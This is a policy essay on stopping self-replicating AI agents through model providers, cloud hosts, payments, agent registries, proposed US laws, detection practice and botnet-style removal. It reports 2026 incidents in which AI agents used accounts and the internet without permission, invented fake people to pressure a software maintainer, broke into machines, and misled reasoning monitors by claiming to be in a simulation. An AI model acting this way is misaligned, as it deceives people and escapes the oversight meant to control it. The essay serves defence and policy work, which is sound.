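A law can't deter software directly. A court order has no effect on an agent unless its developer trained it to comply or somebody shuts it down. Officials therefore have to enforce rules through the people and companies that an agent depends on. Any agent needs a model, a computer and an internet connection, and it also needs money unless it steals.

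### Five places to intervene

The table covers an agent that breaks into machines (version 1), one that rents them and has no owner (version 2), and one that rents them for an accountable person (version 3).

| Where | Who acts | What they need to know | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | The developer | How well the model replicates in tests | All three, but only before anyone downloads the file |
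| Cloud and model accounts | The host or model provider | Who the customer is and what the account is doing | Versions 2 and 3, and version 1 if it rents its model |
| Payments | Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Whose money it is, or which wallet a court has named | Versions 2 and 3 |
| Network connections | Internet providers | Which addresses are sending hostile traffic | Mainly version 1 |
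| Insecure devices | Manufacturers, shops and owners | Which devices have known flaws | Version 1 |

A company that rents out a model can cut off every agent that uses it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep that ability. According to Ted Lieu's office, it would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, it can't shut down the copies that other people run.

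Withholding weights also hinders defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of July's break-in with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The same model drove the worm in Anthropic's eight-machine test, so a rule that had stopped its release would have hindered both the analysis and the worm.

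An agent that rents its machines might also be stopped by cutting off its money. A bank can freeze an account, and the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze coins held in a particular wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, so an agent that holds Bitcoin is harder to cut off, although the agent still has to find a host that accepts it.

Version 1 pays for little or nothing, so stopping it depends more on networks and devices. An internet provider can block hostile traffic or warn a customer about an infected television box, but it can't easily recognise an agent that is quietly using a rented model, because the traffic looks like anyone else's. Manufacturers can make new devices harder to break into, and the UK has banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024, but neither measure protects the boxes people already own.

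### Agent identifiers and registries

Several proposals would give each agent an identifier that leads to an accountable person, including the national registry that Hoel and Aguirre recommend. For Alice and her agent BobClaw, a registry might work like this:

1. Alice proves who she is and registers BobClaw.
2. The registry issues a digital certificate, a file that other computers can check but can't forge.
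3. When BobClaw tries to rent a server, the host checks the certificate and asks the registry whether it is still valid.
4. If BobClaw causes harm, the victim reports the identifier, and the registry can trace Alice and cancel the certificate.

The host doesn't need to know Alice's name. The registry could keep it private unless a court or a victim with a plausible claim asked for it.

A copy inherits its parent's files, which may include the certificate, so two hundred copies could all present the same one. The registry would have to issue a separate certificate for each server and count how many were in use. If Alice's limit were five copies and each certificate lasted a day, a host would refuse the sixth copy, and any certificate Alice did not renew would expire within a day. Short-lived certificates would also be less useful to a thief.

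The main weakness of registration is that people who release an agent to break the rules won't register it. Registration therefore works mostly by letting hosts, banks and websites refuse agents that have no identifier. Some hosts will accept them anyway, and an agent needs only one such host to run.

Refusal can still make copying more expensive. The agent in the earlier example earns $30 a day, pays $24 a day for its server and needs $100 to make a copy. If the hosts that accept unregistered agents charge 25% more, it has nothing left to spend on copies. An agent that earns $49 a day could pay double the usual price, but it would have only $1 a day left and would need 100 days to save for a copy instead of four. Refusal therefore lowers the copying rate in the growth formula, even if nobody finds or removes any agents.

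An unregistered agent could also pose as a human customer. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent invented several people to influence a software maintainer, so a host would learn little by just asking customers whether they are human. Registration needs to be backed by checks on customers.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

The US government proposed such checks in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) announced a rule that would have required companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify foreign customers' identities. According to the consulting firm Ankura, the minimum details included a customer's name, address, and means and source of payment.

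The rule never took effect. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it drew on a 2021 executive order on malicious hacking and President Biden's executive order on AI. The Trump administration repealed only the AI order, so the repeal did not by itself end the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in a version based on a March 2025 copy. Commerce does not appear to have completed it since.

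Even a final rule would have left large gaps for self-replicating agents. The rule was aimed at foreign customers, so a host would not have had to verify Alice's identity in the same way if she lived in Ohio. A check when an account opens also can't show that the customer later died, as the agent's owner did in version 2. Hosts would need to repeat the check, perhaps once a year, and suspend the account if nobody replied.

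A host that notices something suspicious may also be barred from reporting it. According to Representative Josh Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026), the law generally prohibits companies from giving the government customers' content or records. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The bill is about China's access to advanced chips, but a similar exception would help more with suspected self-replicating agents, since a host that can only close an account leaves the agent's other copies running elsewhere.

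### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler proposed a different bill in September 2026, in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would include logs that nobody could secretly alter and a "continuous, machine-readable inventory" of an organisation's agents.

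*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, adds that organisations would learn how to verify who built and operates each agent without relying on a vendor's word, and would be able to cut off an agent's access at any time. An inventory would have been useful in the early weeks of OpenAI's incident, although a list of approved agents doesn't show what those agents are doing.

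The bill would help most with agents inside an organisation's own network. If a worm installed a copy on an office server, the copy would not match anything in the inventory, and staff could investigate. A copy on a rented server is harder to find this way, because the host may see only a customer running software.

The standards would also be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. NIST would have a year to write them after the bill became law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Companies that sell network security, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, support the bill. They may well be right that it is needed, but they would also sell some of the tools for meeting the standards.

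A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, Axios reports. The vetting would give hosts a reason to trust some agents more than others, but it would do little about an agent someone built at home from a downloaded model.

### Detection and disclosure in 2026

An inventory or registry helps only if somebody notices when an agent does something it shouldn't. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how long this takes. According to the accounts published so far, none of them involved an agent replicating itself by setting up a working copy on another machine. OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of agents, but OpenAI had started them itself.

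| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | About 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face that week; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 25 to 28 July | The institute's security team, on 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Before 30 July | Anthropic, when it searched its past tests | 30 July |
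| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | After 31 August |

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the first break-in. The company reported it to law enforcement and announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an OpenAI team had seen an agent communicating with others and using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the connection to Hugging Face the next day. Politicians have criticised a delay of nearly two weeks, but that figure doesn't count the time since the May warning, which came almost eight weeks before OpenAI understood what had happened.

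Disclosure was also gradual. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Moody describes a separate case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki. The public learned of it only in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known for many months. The independent investigation by METR (2026) mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so outsiders still rely largely on OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings and the company's response.

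The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted much faster once it noticed a problem. Its security team saw unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then, agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for about three days. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI told GitHub, whose platform the agents had used, and contacted others affected before or around the time it published its findings, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August. AISI admits that it had no system designed to watch the agents as they worked, so it relied on general security monitoring to catch the activity.

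Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did, and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. One contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It found the same four cases, each involving a single copy of Claude, and no others as severe.

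Anthropic also tested whether newer monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which can block an action, detected this kind of behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them. A regulator should therefore want monitors that check an agent's actions as well as its explanations.

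A duty to report incidents can't fix slow detection, because the duty begins only once a company knows about an incident, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. A stronger rule would also require developers to keep transcripts and search them within a fixed time. The searches would be expensive, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a company could automate most of the work.

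These incidents probably make detection look easier than it would be for a self-replicating agent. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all had records of their own agents and could switch them off. A host that rents a server to an ownerless agent normally has neither the transcripts nor permission to read them. The agents in these incidents were also attacking or deceiving people, which attracts attention. An agent that only rented servers and sold blog posts would give a host less to notice and less reason to worry.

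### Removing copies from other people's computers

Police already have some experience removing unwanted software from large numbers of computers. Taking down a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled remotely, usually starts with the server that sends the commands. The PlugX malware is especially relevant because one version copied itself through USB sticks and kept spreading after its operators had apparently abandoned it.

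In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for the internet address that one version of the PlugX malware contacted for instructions. Between 90,000 and 100,000 other internet addresses were soon contacting it every day. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so whoever controlled the address could remove it from infected machines.

In August 2024, the FBI obtained the first of nine court warrants to send that command to computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired in early January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. According to court papers, at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use several addresses, and some owners had probably removed PlugX themselves, so the exact number of machines that stayed infected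 is unknown, but it may well have been in the thousands. The command also couldn't clean infected USB sticks that weren't plugged in.

PlugX was unusually easy to remove because every copy contacted one address and deleted itself on command. The same method could work on agents that share a control point, such as the video-sharing servers that all installed updates from one repository. An AI worm that carried its own weights might have no such point. Defenders would then have to find and clean each infected machine separately, or repair the flaw the worm used, faster than it made new copies, and five months would be far too slow if the population doubled every four days.

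### Copies in other countries

The FBI's warrants covered only computers in the United States. French authorities ran their own operation against PlugX and helped other countries clean their machines, but each country had to decide whether its law allowed police to change a stranger's computer. The agent in Palisade's experiment crossed three borders, so removing it and its copies would have involved four legal systems.

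Countries can act faster across borders by agreeing on procedures in advance. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires members to keep a contact point open day and night and lets one country ask another to preserve computer data quickly. But preserving evidence doesn't stop an agent. A treaty on self-replicating agents could let a host suspend a suspected copy for a day or two at another member's request, while a court in the host's country decided what to do next. The host would save the agent's files first to limit the damage from a mistaken suspension.

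Some hosts will be in countries that don't join. Governments can still pressure those hosts through their customers and suppliers. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to ransomware criminals. Such sanctions can make a host more expensive or less reliable to use, and a modest price rise can stop an agent with little money from making copies. Sanctions do much less against version 1, which doesn't need to pay a host and can spread through homes in a country whose government won't cooperate.

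### Who pays when there is no owner

If investigators find the person who released an agent, that person may face criminal charges and have to pay for the damage. If they find nobody, taxpayers pay for the police operation, the owner of an infected television box pays to replace it, and the customer cheated by an ownerless agent loses $3,000.

Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, using a levy on insurers. Hosts and model providers could pay into a similar fund for victims of agents with no identifiable owner. If hosts in one country rented out 10 million servers and paid 10 cents a month for each, the fund would collect $12 million a year, enough to cover the $10 million loss in the earlier example of a thousand copies.

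Honest customers would pay some of this cost through higher prices. That seems easier to justify if the levy depends on how careful each host is. A host that checked its customers every year and refused copies above their limit could pay 5 cents a month, while one that accepted anonymous payments in advance could pay a dollar. The second host could still rent a server to an ownerless agent, but it would pay more toward the damage such agents cause.
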